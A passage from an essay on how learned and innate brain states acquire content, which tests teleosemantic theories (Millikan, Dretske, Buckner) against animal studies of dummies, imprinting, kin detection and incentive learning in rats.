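This revision complicates the rat example. S2 might have disappeared just because blue things never brought food, and might have done so even without S1. Under the revised theory, the two synapses must also compete for something, such as space on the neuron they both connect to. Such competition is plausible in a real brain, but it doesn't follow from the fact that one synapse led to reward and the other didn't.

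### Functions inherited from the learning mechanism

Millikan's solution relies on what she calls derived functions, and it does not require selection among synapses. A derived function comes from the function of a mechanism and the present surroundings. In her example, a chameleon's skin has a mechanism whose function is to match whatever the animal is sitting on. If the chameleon sits on something in a shade no chameleon has met before, the mechanism has the function of producing that shade, and the new colour has the function of hiding the chameleon there.

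Roloff argues in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that this solves the problem of novel contents. People could have an evolved mechanism whose function is to form concepts of whatever they have just experienced. When someone first hears about democracy, the mechanism produces a concept whose function is to collect information about democracy. This could also explain what people learn from books, which was Kingsbury's difficult case.

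Garson and Papineau themselves rely on derived functions to explain classical conditioning, in which a dog learns that a bell precedes food. The neurons for the bell and the food become connected because they fire together, whether or not the connection is useful, so no selection among synapses gives the connection a function.

Derived functions still depend on a description of what the mechanism is supposed to match. The function of a gosling's imprinting mechanism might be to learn whatever is in view or to learn the gosling's mother. A gosling that imprints on a box has learned correctly only under the first description. We can't choose between these descriptions without already knowing what the innate circuit is for.

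### Recruitment by conditioning

Dretske's 1988 account also used conditioning to explain how states gain new content. Suppose a state C in an animal's brain indicates a condition F, and the animal gets a reward for making a certain movement when F holds. Conditioning then makes C cause the movement. As Stich explains the theory, this happens *because* C indicates F, so C acquires the function of indicating F and therefore represents it. Dretske called this process recruitment.

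Recruitment is meant to show how content helps explain behaviour. When the rat sees something red, activity in its brain triggers feeding. The brain now has the connection between that activity and feeding partly because red things were linked to food in the past.

Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, argues that this account faces a dilemma. If C must correlate perfectly with F during learning, C has a definite content, but it can misrepresent only after the animal leaves the setting in which it learned. But animals make mistakes while learning, and they keep learning throughout their lives. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, also concluded that Dretske's appeal to learning doesn't secure the possibility of misrepresentation.

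If an imperfect correlation is enough to determine content, the content is as indeterminate as the frog's. Conditioning depends only on how well things correlate with reward, and flies, prey and small dark moving specks all correlate with it to some extent.

### The saccharin test

S1 became stronger because of a signal in the rat's brain. So far we have assumed that food was the reward, but suppose that an innate circuit produced this signal in response to a sweet taste. Saccharin tastes sweet but provides no energy, so we can use it to separate the cue from the target.

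One rat might learn that red things contain sugar, while another learns that they contain saccharin. If sweetness is the only thing that triggers reward, both rats will learn in exactly the same way. With a reward of 1 and a learning rate of 0.5, the value each rat gives to red things will rise from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875 over its first three meals.

If S1 gets its function from what kept it in place during the rat's life, then the saccharin rat's S1 is for getting something sweet, because it never got the rat any nourishment. If S1 instead has a derived function, it is for finding nourishment, since the learning mechanism evolved because it led animals to nourishing things. On a consumer theory, its signal has then been false at every meal.

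Garson and Papineau think these two ways of assigning functions give the same results in all familiar kinds of learning, though addictive drugs may be an exception. Drugs such as cocaine cause dopamine release without any biologically rewarding outcome. This release strengthens synapses that would have the function of making the user seek the drug, even though the learning mechanism did not evolve to produce such behaviour. Roloff replies that these synapses still have derived functions, because something can inherit a function even if the process that made it was not entirely normal.

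Saccharin makes the disagreement harder to avoid. We can say that cocaine hijacks the learning mechanism by bypassing the usual causes of reward. But saccharin triggers the innate circuit through sweetness, the cue the circuit evolved to detect, and everything after that happens as it would with sugar.

Even the sugar rat's S1 may have more than one function. Garson and Papineau suggest in a footnote that selection for dopamine release also operates in ordinary learning, where it usually favours the same behaviour as selection for rewarding outcomes. S1 would then be for both getting food and causing dopamine release, and we could equally well add getting something sweet.

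### Whether learning narrows the content

There is a good argument that learned states inherit the indeterminacy of the reward circuit. One could say that selection favoured catching food in the frog's case, because being small and dark doesn't nourish a frog. For the sugar rat, the same reasoning supports the view that S1 is about sweetness. S1 would still have survived if the red things had been sweet but not nourishing, and would have disappeared if they had been nourishing but not sweet. Nourishment explains why rats have the taste circuit, but sweetness explains why this rat has S1. To say that S1 is about food, we have to appeal to the evolution of the circuit, and we then need to know whether the circuit's own signal is about food.

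Shea discusses a rat that finds food in a maze, which reinforces both its route and the computations that produced it. On Shea's view, learning and natural selection both help to explain why the rat can find the food. If the food contains sugar, the two explanations are consistent. If it contains only saccharin, learning has stabilised a way of reaching something sweet, while natural selection favoured abilities that led to nourishment. Shea would then need a reason to prefer one explanation, or would have to accept that the content is indeterminate.

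The opposing argument, that learning narrows content, builds on Dretske's point about animals that keep learning new signs of the same thing. Suppose our rat also learns that a certain smell and a rustling noise lead to the same meals, and all three signs come to activate one state in its brain. That state is more plausibly about the meals than about any one of the signs.

This is a good reason to think that a learned state can represent more than an appearance, but it doesn't show that the state represents food. The rat learned every one of these signs through the same sweet taste, so these signs, and any more it learns this way, will lead to sweetness as well as to food.

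A second innate reward would help more. Suppose a rise in blood sugar some time after a meal is also rewarding. Sugar then brings two rewards and saccharin only one, so the rat could learn to prefer sugar, and sweetness alone would not explain what it had learned. One could still say that its state represents "something sweet that is followed by a rise in blood sugar". But as we add more innate rewards, such descriptions become longer and "food" becomes a better explanation of why the rewards go together. So the number of independent innate signals that guide learning matters more for narrowing content towards the target than the number of new cues the animal picks up.

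### Content and future correction

Buckner proposes that the content of a learned state depends on how the animal would later correct it. On this view, a state is about whatever it would most likely come to indicate better if further learning in the animal's present environment changed it. The relevant errors are failed predictions about what the animal will sense next, so they are not limited to errors about reward.

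Buckner's model is a neural network that the neuroscientists Mark Gluck and Catherine Myers proposed to explain learning in the hippocampus. The network receives information that other parts of the brain have already processed, predicts what it will receive next, and adjusts its connections to reduce the error in its predictions. Because it has too few internal units to memorise everything, it comes to treat situations alike if they lead to the same results and to separate them if they lead to different ones. Over time, its categories tend to converge on groups of features that reliably occur together, such as the features of ducks.

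Suppose someone mistakes a plastic decoy for a duck. They expect it to quack, and when it doesn't, they learn to pay more attention to quacking and less to shape, so nobody has to tell them it wasn't a duck. On this theory, their concept was already about ducks when they made the mistake, because further corrections would make it better at picking out ducks. Similarly, when Buckner's three-year-old daughter called a tiger a "big kitty", her concept was about cats, because she would very probably learn to exclude tigers from it.

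The theory also suggests experiments. Ravens hide food more carefully when another raven is watching, but they might be responding only to the direction of the other bird's gaze. Buckner describes an experiment in which ravens first learned to spy through a peephole on an experimenter who was hiding food. Later, the ravens hid food near an open peephole while a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven. They behaved as they did when another raven could see them, although there was no gaze to respond to. Buckner concludes that they had represented seeing all along, because they could learn a new sign of it, but some sceptics remain unconvinced.

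On Buckner's theory, what our saccharin rat represents depends on what it would do after many more meals. If it would come to expect to feel full, find that it doesn't, and learn to tell saccharin from nourishing food, then its state was about food from the start, and it was mistaken about the saccharin at its first meals. If it would treat the two alike forever, its state was never about food. We could test this by continuing to feed the rat, which wouldn't settle a dispute about its evolutionary history.

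Buckner's theory has the awkward implication that two rats with identical brains could represent different things if their environments differed. In a world where everything sweet contained saccharin, a rat might never get the evidence it needed to separate sweetness from food. Buckner accepts this implication. A defender of Millikan could object that Buckner confuses what a state is about with how well the animal could learn to detect it. Buckner replies that we shouldn't attribute contents to animals that go beyond anything they could ever learn to distinguish.

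A circuit that can't learn has no content of this kind. Fodor noted that he sometimes swats at something that only looks like a fly but can recover from the mistake, whereas frogs will "go on going for bee-bees forever". Buckner allows that such frogs may have a more basic kind of content that comes from natural selection. So the theory leaves open whether the frog's signal is about food or small dark things.

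The same applies to the rat's taste circuit if it can't learn. The rat might discover that saccharin doesn't nourish it, while the circuit kept responding to saccharin as before. The rat's learned state could then be about food even if the innate signal that trained it was only about sweetness. In Byrnes's sketch of imprinting, the second circuit does learn, but only for a few hours. If a gosling sees only a box in that time, all the circuit's changes make it better at responding to the box, so on Buckner's theory it represents the box. A concept that the gosling keeps revising for weeks could still come to be about geese, because the gosling would get some evidence of its mistake each time the box failed to behave like a goose.

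## Behavioural studies that separate the cue from its usual object

When a chick is in trouble, its mother usually sees it struggling and hears it calling at the same time, so watching her run to help doesn't show which of the two she is responding to. Lorenz tested the two separately. A hen that could see a chick struggling under a glass dome but couldn't hear it did nothing, whereas she ran at once to a distress call from behind a screen.

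Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, described this experiment and many like it. The experimenter can present the target without the cue, as with the silent chick, or the cue without the target, usually by making a dummy. Tinbergen's best-known dummies were for male three-spined sticklebacks, small fish whose bellies turn red in spring and which attack other males that enter their territories. In more than 20 territories, the owners attacked models with red undersides much more intensely than models in neutral colours, and making the models more lifelike made little difference. A red back worked far less well than a red belly, so the position of the red was part of the cue. A male raised alone responded in the same way before it had ever seen another stickleback, which is good evidence that the response rule is innate.

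Such results are easy to overinterpret. Male grayling butterflies chase passing females and will also chase paper models. They seldom chase a pale model that glides, but they chase it more often if the experimenter darkens it or makes it flutter. So the fact that males sometimes chase a pale model doesn't show that darkness is irrelevant, and the experimenter has to compare how often they chase each kind. The colour of the models made no difference, and Tinbergen thought for a long time that the species was colour-blind, until he tested males that were looking for flowers and found that they strongly preferred yellow and blue.

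Tinbergen concluded that an innate releasing mechanism, his term for the circuit that responds to a cue, is specific to a reaction rather than to an object. For example, a female stickleback follows a red fish to the nest, but once inside she lays her eggs only after the male prods her repeatedly with his snout, and prodding her with a trembling glass rod works just as well. The two reactions depend on different cues, so she doesn't seem to have a single innate detector for mates.

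As with the frog and the pellet, the stickleback's attack on a dummy shows what triggers the response, but not whether the fish has made a mistake. But it would be harder to say that an animal's state was only about one cue if several unrelated cues led to the same response, or if the animal stopped responding to a cue that no longer led to the target.

### Toads and moving strips

Jörg-Peter Ewert and his colleagues have tested common toads with dummies since the early 1960s. A toad sits in a glass vessel while a motor moves a piece of black card around it against a white background, and the experimenters count how often the toad turns to follow the card. Ewert reports in *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* that toads treat the card as prey if it is long in the direction in which it moves, up to a limit, but not if it is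 long at right angles to its movement. The laboratory calls these arrangements "worm" and "antiworm". A horizontal strip is a worm when it moves sideways and an antiworm when it moves up or down, so the cue is a relation between shape and motion.

Tadpoles, which are vegetarian, don't make this distinction, but young toads do after metamorphosis, even if they have never caught anything. The cue is broader than the nickname suggests, because beetles, woodlice and millipedes also move lengthwise. Ewert therefore says that the cue picks out a category of potential prey.

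A healthy toad snaps at the front end of a black strip on a white background, where a worm's head would be. If the strip is white and the background black, it snaps at the back end and usually misses. Its visual system is probably locating the edge where the scene gets darker, which is at the front of a dark object and the back of a light one.

Toads can distinguish more than their first response suggests. Wang and Ewert (1992), in *Configurational pattern discrimination responsible for dishabituation in common toads Bufo bufo (L.)*, used eight worm-like patterns, including triangles, rectangles and shapes with dots, all of the same length and height. Toads that hadn't seen the patterns before hunted all eight about equally. Wang and Ewert then showed a toad one pattern until it turned fewer than three times a minute, which usually took 40 to 60 minutes, and swapped in another. They tested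 ten toads with each pair of patterns in one order and ten in the reverse order. Some patterns revived the hunting and others didn't, which shows that the toads could tell them apart and that a circuit's responses are a poor guide to what the whole animal can distinguish.

The toad loses interest in the card, but toads also stop responding to real prey that keeps moving in the same place. They start again when the same object appears elsewhere in their field of view. The loss of interest therefore looks more like ignoring repetition than like discovering that the card isn't food.

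Valdez and Nishikawa (1997) note that researchers have described the feeding of frogs as stereotyped, with a few fixed patterns of action. Yet Ewert found that toads that learned to associate a hand with food lost much of their selectivity, and he suggests that this learning makes them readier to hunt antiworms and even objects that resemble predators. This is some evidence that the response can follow the food and not just the original cue, but it is weak because the toads became less discriminating and did not learn a more accurate sign of food.

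### Gull chicks and model bills

Herring gull chicks peck at a red patch on their parent's yellow bill, and the parent brings up food. In 1937 Friedrich Goethe offered chicks two stuffed gull heads, one with its patch painted yellow. Two chicks from a nest pecked 66 times at the red patch and 26 times at the painted head. Chicks also peck at cherries and the red soles of rubber shoes.

Tinbergen extended the experiment with cardboard heads whose patches had different colours. *Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) points out that in the original data the chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one, although the result became a textbook example of an innate preference for red. Tinbergen later attributed this to having shown the red-patched model more often than the others, and he adjusted the figures. In later publications he described showing all the models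 equally often, which he had never done.

ten Cate and colleagues did both experiments with replicas of the original models. When they showed the red patch more often, the chicks lost interest in it and it was not the favourite. When they showed all the models equally often, red came first. Tinbergen's correction was therefore about right. Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of ten Cate, recounts in a blog post that the data sheets had stayed in Leiden when Tinbergen left for Oxford, and that students on a course suggested the replication. The episode also shows that a test with dummies measures the innate response together with whatever the animal has learned in the last few minutes.

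In 1950 Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck reported that chicks pecked more at a long, thin red rod with three white stripes near its end than at a model of a gull's head. Biologists call such an exaggerated dummy a supernormal stimulus. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought a chick crouching in the nest sees its parent's bill from below, so the red patch looks long and thin.

Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, tested this explanation with 31 incubator-hatched chicks of a related species that had never seen a parent. In 30 seconds they pecked the striped rod 21.7 times on average, a cardboard head seen from the side 17.1 times, and one seen from below 16.2 times. The rod again drew the most pecks, but the view from below drew no more than the side view, so the explanation is probably wrong.

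Supernormal stimuli complicate theories on which the signal represents the cue. No ancestral chick met a striped red rod, so selection can't have favoured chicks for responding to one. A defender of Neander would have to say that the signal represents features that ancestral bills did have, such as being red and narrow, and that the rod has them to an unusual degree. So even on these theories, we can't tell what a signal represents just by finding the dummy that draws the strongest response.

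It is also unclear whether chicks treat the rod as a parent's bill or as food. Ross-Smith describes an earlier study by Michael Conover and Don Miller in which chicks called at model heads but were nearly silent while pecking vigorously at rods. Conover and Miller concluded that the chicks took the rods for food rather than a parent's bill. Ross-Smith found that chicks preferred food that shared some of the rod's features, which fits this idea, but couldn't rule out that the response to rods is an accident of how the chicks' nervous system works. If Conover and Miller are right, counting pecks combines two responses with different targets.

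The innate preference doesn't always match the parent well. *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns Sterna macrura* reports that tern chicks pecked more at a red bill with a black tip, the winter colour, than at a plain red bill, which their parents have in the breeding season. Experience can improve the match. Ross-Smith mentions a black-headed gull chick reared by kittiwakes, another species of gull, whose preferences came to resemble those of kittiwake chicks within three days.

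### What chicks prefer to follow

Geese can imprint on boots and boxes, so Byrnes assumes in his model of imprinting that the innate detector is not very discerning. Experiments on domestic chicks suggest that it is somewhat more selective. In 1985 Mark Johnson, Johan Bolhuis and Gabriel Horn showed chicks hatched in the dark either a red box or a stuffed jungle fowl, the wild ancestor of the chicken. They then offered each chick both objects. Two hours after training, chicks tended to prefer the object they had seen. After a day, the preferences of both groups had shifted towards the fowl. Chicks that had seen neither object also came to prefer the fowl.

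Johnson and Horn then tested which features mattered. In experiments published in 1988, chicks preferred an intact stuffed fowl to one that had been cut up and jumbled, but the preference disappeared if the jumbled fowl's head and neck were left in one piece. The chicks did not prefer the intact fowl to a stuffed duck, or even to a stuffed polecat, which preys on chickens. The cue therefore seems to be the arrangement of a head and neck, largely regardless of species.

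The experiments don't settle whether a chick approaching the polecat has made a mistake, but they show that a chick that has started to imprint on a box still has an unlearned preference, involving different brain tissue, for something more like a hen. This preference is an evolved but limited way to correct a bad start. It will usually lead the chick to a hen if one is nearby, though a polecat would satisfy it too.

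### Monkeys and toy snakes

Rhesus monkeys that grow up in the wild are usually terrified of snakes, while most that grow up in laboratories are not. Laboratory monkeys can learn the fear quickly by watching a frightened monkey. Michael Cook and Susan Mineka wanted to know whether the monkeys would learn to fear anything this way, or whether snakes were special.

In experiments published in 1989, Michael Cook and Susan Mineka edited videotapes so that the same kind of frightened behaviour seemed to be a response to different objects. Some monkeys saw another monkey apparently reacting with fear to a toy snake or toy crocodile, while others saw it apparently reacting to flowers or a toy rabbit. After 12 sessions, the monkeys had learned to fear the toy snake and the toy crocodile, but not the flowers or the rabbit.

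In a further study in 1990, Cook and Mineka tested whether the flowers were harder to see or less interesting than the snakes. Monkeys had to use the videotaped snakes or flowers to work out where to find food. They learned equally fast with both, so the earlier difference was specific to fear.

Tooby and colleagues cite Mineka's earlier work on monkeys as one of their examples of animals with knowledge that no general learning procedure could have given them. However, the monkeys are born with a readiness to learn a fear, not the fear itself. The crocodile result also suggests that the cue is broader than "snake" and might be something that reptiles share.

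Nobuyuki Kawai separated two of the possible cues in a 2024 study. Monkeys that had never met a real snake had to find the odd picture out in a grid. They found a snake among salamanders faster than a salamander among snakes. But when Kawai edited snake scales onto the salamanders, the monkeys found them as quickly as they found snakes. This suggests that scales are an important cue for noticing snakes, although noticing a picture quickly is not the same as fearing it.

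### Newborn babies and faces

In 1975 Carolyn Goren and colleagues slowly moved head-shaped boards in front of 40 babies whose median age was nine minutes. The babies turned their heads and eyes further to follow a simple drawing of a face than the same features jumbled or a blank board. Many psychologists doubted the result, so Johnson and colleagues repeated the experiment in 1991 and again found that babies in their first hour followed the face furthest. At a second hospital, they found that the arrangement of the features and some of their details both mattered. In older babies, the preference for following faces declined during the second month.

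This decline is puzzling if babies are gradually learning about faces. John Morton and Johnson explained it with two processes, partly by analogy with the chicks. The first, Conspec, is an innate mechanism that turns a newborn towards anything with roughly the structure of a face, such as three dark blobs in the positions of the eyes and mouth. The second, Conlern, is a system in the cortex that learns what particular faces look like. Conspec gives Conlern plenty of faces to learn from, and Conspec's influence on behaviour fades as the cortex takes over.

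Francesca Simion, Viola Macchi Cassia, Chiara Turati and their colleagues proposed a simpler explanation. Newborns often prefer patterns with more elements in the top half than the bottom, and a face is one such pattern because it has two eyes above one mouth. In a 2004 study, newborns preferred a photograph of a face with jumbled features if more of the features were at the top. They showed no preference between a normal face and a jumbled one that was equally top-heavy.

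Other results are hard to explain by top-heaviness alone. In 2005 Teresa Farroni and colleagues found that newborns' preference for an upright face-like pattern disappeared when the features were light on a dark background. It returned when each light feature contained a dark spot, like the pupil of an eye. Orsola Rosa-Salva and colleagues found in 2010 that newly hatched chicks preferred a face-like pattern to another that was just as top-heavy. These studies suggest that the innate preference, at least in chicks, is more specific to faces than a general preference for top-heavy patterns would be, but the cue is still very simple.

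This dispute matters even on Millikan's theory, where content doesn't usually depend on the details of the cue. If the preference evolved because it led babies to look at faces, the newborn's state could be about faces, in which case a baby who follows a painted board has made an error. But if the preference is a side effect of how the visual system handles any pattern, finding faces may not be its function. The state would then not be about faces on any theory that bases content on selected effects, however reliably it led babies to look at them.

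### Siblings and people who grow up together

Researchers cannot use dummies to test how people respond to siblings, but some societies have raised unrelated children together as if they were siblings. In 1891 Edward Westermarck proposed that people who live closely together in early childhood feel little sexual attraction to each other as adults. This would normally prevent incest between siblings. If living together in early childhood is the cue, it should also reduce attraction between unrelated people.

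On Israeli kibbutzim, children of similar ages used to live together in small groups away from their parents. Joseph Shepher examined records of 2,769 marriages among people who had grown up on kibbutzim and found only 14 between members of the same group. None of these 14 couples had spent all of their first six years together. Critics replied that the low number means little without an estimate of how many such marriages to expect, since each group was small and young people met many others during military service.

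Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai questioned the result more directly in 2009. They interviewed 60 people who had grown up on kibbutzim. Few reported any aversion to their peers, and some reported strong attraction. Shor and Simchai thought that social pressure within the group better explained the lack of relationships. In 2012, however, Debra Lieberman and Thalma Lobel found that kibbutz peers who had lived together longer felt more sexual aversion to one another and were more willing to help one another. The kibbutz evidence therefore supports a weaker effect than the marriage records first suggested.

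The evidence from Taiwan is stronger because the people involved did marry. In a minor marriage, a family adopted a young girl and raised her with the son she would later marry. Arthur Wolf compared these couples with couples who first met as adults. In one sample, about 46% of 132 minor marriages involved divorce or adultery, compared with about 10% of 171 ordinary marriages. Using records of more than 14,000 women, Wolf later found that minor marriages also produced fewer children.

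These marriages differed in other ways too. They had less prestige, families often treated adopted daughters badly, and the couple might have resented having no choice. Wolf's best reply was to compare minor marriages with one another. Girls who joined the family later also had low status and no choice, but the effects were greatest when the girl had arrived before she was about three. Westermarck's hypothesis predicts this pattern, though the comparison doesn't rule out every difference in how families treated girls of different ages.

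Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007) looked for the cues that people use to detect siblings in ordinary families. They asked several hundred people how much they helped each sibling, whether they would donate a kidney to them, and how disgusting they found the idea of sex with them. An older child can often see its mother caring for a newborn, which is strong evidence that the baby is a sibling. For people who had seen this, the number of years they had lived with the sibling made little difference to their answers. Younger siblings can't have seen their mother caring for an older sibling as a newborn, and among them, more years of living together predicted more help and more disgust. Daniel Sznycer and colleagues later found a similar pattern for helping in samples from several countries, including Belgium, Argentina and Dominica.

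These studies relied on people's memories and self-reports, and families in which children live together for longer may differ in other ways. Familiarity alone could also lead people to help someone they have known for many years, but it doesn't explain why years of living together matter so much less to those who saw the sibling as a newborn, or why the same cues predict both generosity and disgust.

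Two unrelated cues thus seem to affect the same two responses, help and sexual aversion. This makes it more plausible that the state is about the target, since being a sibling explains why both cues should matter and why the two responses should go together. One could still say that the state represents "someone my mother nursed or someone I grew up with". The list of cues seems to be fixed, so the problem Dretske faced with innate detectors remains.

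Kin detection also shows that an innate response can persist when a person knows the facts. Lieberman and colleagues found that the cues predicted how people felt even when the cues conflicted with people's beliefs about who was related to them. A man in a minor marriage knew that his wife was not his sister. If part of his brain represented her as his sister, the mistake was in the innate circuit's signal, and his learned concept of a sister did not correct it.

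## Experiments that change an animal's needs

What people know about their relatives may not change how they feel, and a similar question arises about bodily needs. Even if a thirsty rat has learned exactly how to get a drink, its thirst may not lead it to use that knowledge.

To test this, experimenters teach an animal about an outcome, such as a sweet drink, while the animal is in one bodily state. They then change that state and bring back the lever or signal that went with the outcome, but withhold the outcome. If a newly thirsty rat still got the drink, it could learn how good the drink now was, and a change in its behaviour might only reflect that new learning. Without the drink, an immediate change has to come from combining the new need with what the rat already knew.

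### Sugar water and thirst

In the late 1980s the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and G. R. Dawson trained hungry rats to press a lever and pull a chain. One action earned sugar water and the other food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty and let them press and pull without reward. Sugar water relieves thirst and dry pellets don't, but *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992) reports that the rats favoured the action that had earned sugar water only if they had already consumed both rewards while thirsty. Rats without that experience showed no preference. Dickinson and Dawson called the missing step incentive learning, which means learning how good an outcome is in a given bodily state by consuming it in that state.

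Lopez and colleagues then studied what happens when thirst goes away. For six days, 32 rats alternated between having free access to water and going 22.5 hours without it. Half of them tasted the drink they would later work for only on thirsty days, and the other half only on days when they had plenty of water. All the rats then learned to press a lever for the drink while thirsty. Before the test, half of each group got free access to water again. This is how much they pressed when the lever no longer produced anything:

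| State when first tasting the drink | State at the test | Presses, as a percentage of the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |

Only the first group pressed reliably less than the others. The second group was no longer thirsty, but it pressed as much as it had during training. When the lever began to deliver the drink again, both groups that weren't thirsty pressed less, relative to training, than the thirsty groups. So the drink was worth less to the second group too, but this didn't affect their pressing until they drank it again.

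These results don't show that the rats were thinking about what the lever would bring, because the test chamber might have reminded them of the drink. Lopez and colleagues therefore taught 24 rats two actions, each of which earned a different drink. Each rat had tasted one drink while thirsty and the other while not thirsty. When tested while not thirsty, the rats did less of the action that had earned the drink they had tasted while not thirsty. The chamber was equally associated with both drinks, so the rats must have known which action earned which drink.

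The same pattern appears when a need increases. In *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999) studied rats that had learned to press a lever while they had plenty of water. When thirsty, the rats pressed more only if they had previously drunk the reward while thirsty. Balleine had found the same for both increases and decreases in hunger, and *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* (2018) extends the finding to mice. In an older study, rats that had learned to avoid a heat lamp in a hot place kept avoiding it in a cold one until they had felt the lamp in the cold.

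There are exceptions. Rats that learn to work for sugar water while thirsty do favour it as soon as they are hungry, probably because thirsty rats eat less and so were already somewhat hungry. Byrnes's *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* describes another case, in which thirsty rats immediately favoured sugar water if it was very dilute. Dickinson and Balleine thought that dilute sugar water might taste much like plain water, which the rats had drunk when thirsty all their lives. So it is hard to be sure that an animal has had no relevant experience. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues found in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* that the amount of training also matters.

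### Sugar water that made rats ill

Experimenters can also make an outcome worse after the animal has learned to work for it. In experiments Balleine and Dickinson published in 1991, thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar water in a single session. Some then got an immediate injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill. Others got the injection too late to connect the illness with the sugar water.

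Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, report that the rats that fell ill straight away pressed less in the test only if they had tasted the sugar water again after the illness. Balleine and Dickinson concluded that the illness changes how the drink will taste next time, and that the rat has to experience the new taste before it stops working for it.

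Byrnes recounts that something similar happened to Dickinson on holiday in Sicily. Dickinson ate watermelon in the afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and set out to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close enough to the stalls to see the fruit, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth.

### A sudden appetite for salt

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013), Robinson and Berridge fitted 12 rats with tubes that delivered liquid straight into the mouth. One metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound before each squirt of salt solution, which was about three times as salty as seawater. A second lever came before sugar water, and nothing followed a third. Pressing the levers made no difference. The rats soon nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, and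 some stayed pressed against the opposite wall.

Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with two drugs that produce a strong appetite for salt, a state new to them. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, and sniffed and nibbled it within a few seconds. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever didn't change, and they still ignored the third lever, so the drugs had not just made them more active or fonder of levers. When their sodium levels had returned to normal, the salt lever lost some of its attraction, though they had not tasted the strong solution since the day of the test.

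This result is a problem for any theory on which the rats had learned only how good or bad the lever was. If a stored value changes only after a reward prediction error, a lever with a value of −1 should still have had that value when the rats first saw it in their new state, because no error had yet occurred. The rats must also have remembered that the lever went with a salty taste.

Robinson and Berridge propose that the brain works out a signal's attraction afresh each time from what it has learned and the body's present state. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, traces this idea to the psychologist Frederick Toates. In the formula that Robinson and Berridge use, the immediate part of a signal's attraction is

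r + log κ

where r is the value learned in the past and κ depends on the body's state. If the state is the same as in training, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the old value stands. To use invented numbers, if r is −2 and the salt appetite raises log κ to 5, the lever's attraction becomes 3. But log κ can't have risen for every signal, or the third lever would have become attractive too. The formula therefore depends on the rat's memory of the salty taste, and it doesn't explain how the appetite finds that memory.

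### Why the results seem to conflict

In Dickinson and Dawson's experiment, thirsty rats behaved as if they did not know that sugar water was especially good for thirst. Robinson and Berridge's rats had only ever found the salt solution disgusting, yet they behaved as if they knew they needed it.

A lack of sodium can be fatal, so one possible explanation is that evolution gave rats an innate rule for responding to it. They would not need such a rule for a lack of water, because they are often thirsty and can learn from experience. But Robinson and Berridge note that in other experiments, rats with a new salt appetite did not choose the actions that had earned salt until they had tasted salt in that state.

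In Byrnes's simplified account of a 1983 study by Dickinson and Nicholas, one group of rats had to press a lever to get salt water but could get plain water without doing anything. The other group had to press for plain water and could get salt water freely. When the experimenters gave the rats a salt appetite and disconnected the lever, both groups pressed it equally often. Rats that had drunk more salt water in the chamber pressed more, however they had got it. So the salt appetite made them press because they were in a place where they had tasted salt, not because they remembered that pressing brought it.

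### The lever and the flap

Balleine's experiments on hunger provided another clue. Rats pressed a lever for food, which arrived in a recess in the wall, called the magazine, and they had to push open a flap to reach it. Rats that had learned to press the lever while hungry still pressed it often when they were full, but they seldom opened the flap. Rats that had learned while full pressed slowly when they were hungry, but they opened the flap often. None of them had eaten the food in the new state. So in the same session, a rat could act as if it knew how good the food now was when opening the flap, but not when pressing the lever.

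Illness had the same effect. Rats that fell ill after drinking sugar water opened the flap less often, whether or not they had tasted it again. Robert Rescorla found that a single illness immediately reduced lever pressing and chain pulling. This may be because his apparatus had no flap, so these actions came directly before the reward. When Balleine and others removed the flap from their own apparatus, lever pressing also became directly sensitive to changes in hunger.

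A lever and a flap differ in many ways, and the flap might smell of food. Balleine and colleagues therefore trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order. Half the rats pressed a lever and then pulled a chain, and the other half did the reverse. After one session in which the sequence earned sugar water, eight rats received an injection of lithium chloride immediately and eight received it six hours later. The next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but performed the first just as much.

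In a further experiment, all 16 rats had the immediate injection. Eight then drank sugar water again and eight drank plain water. The sugar-water group did less of the first action than the other group, while both groups already did little of the second. The difference between the two actions therefore seems to depend on how close each is to the reward, whatever the action is.

### Two explanations

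In *Motivational control of goal directed action*, Dickinson and Balleine (1994) propose two processes to explain these results. One is that signals associated with an outcome can affect behaviour directly, depending on whether the outcome suits the animal's present need. The animal doesn't need to have experienced the outcome in that state. The salt lever was such a signal, and the sight of a flap or chain just before a reward may be another.

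The second process controls actions that the animal performs because it knows what they bring about. The animal assigns a value to the outcome, and a drive can't change that value directly. Hunger makes food more pleasant to eat, and an animal that eats a food while hungry learns to value it more in that state. The pleasure of consuming the outcome therefore connects the drive with the goal. *An Interface Problem*, a set of lecture slides, quotes Dickinson and Balleine's remark that this arrangement frees actions from "the tyranny of primary motivation".

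According to *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* (2022), when animals discover that a new food is nourishing, their desire for it increases far more than their enjoyment of its taste. If so, animals that learned from pleasure alone would have an incomplete idea of which foods are worth working for.

Byrnes explains the difference mainly by timing. On this view, innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem contain a rule such as "if the body lacks salt and salt is about to arrive, give a reward". These circuits have no information about levers. They receive only the outputs of trained predictors, which are learned circuits that predict particular innate signals. A salt predictor becomes strongly active only when the taste is due very soon. In the salt experiment the lever stayed out for eight seconds and the liquid came as soon as it withdrew, so there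 was a salt prediction for the rule to use.

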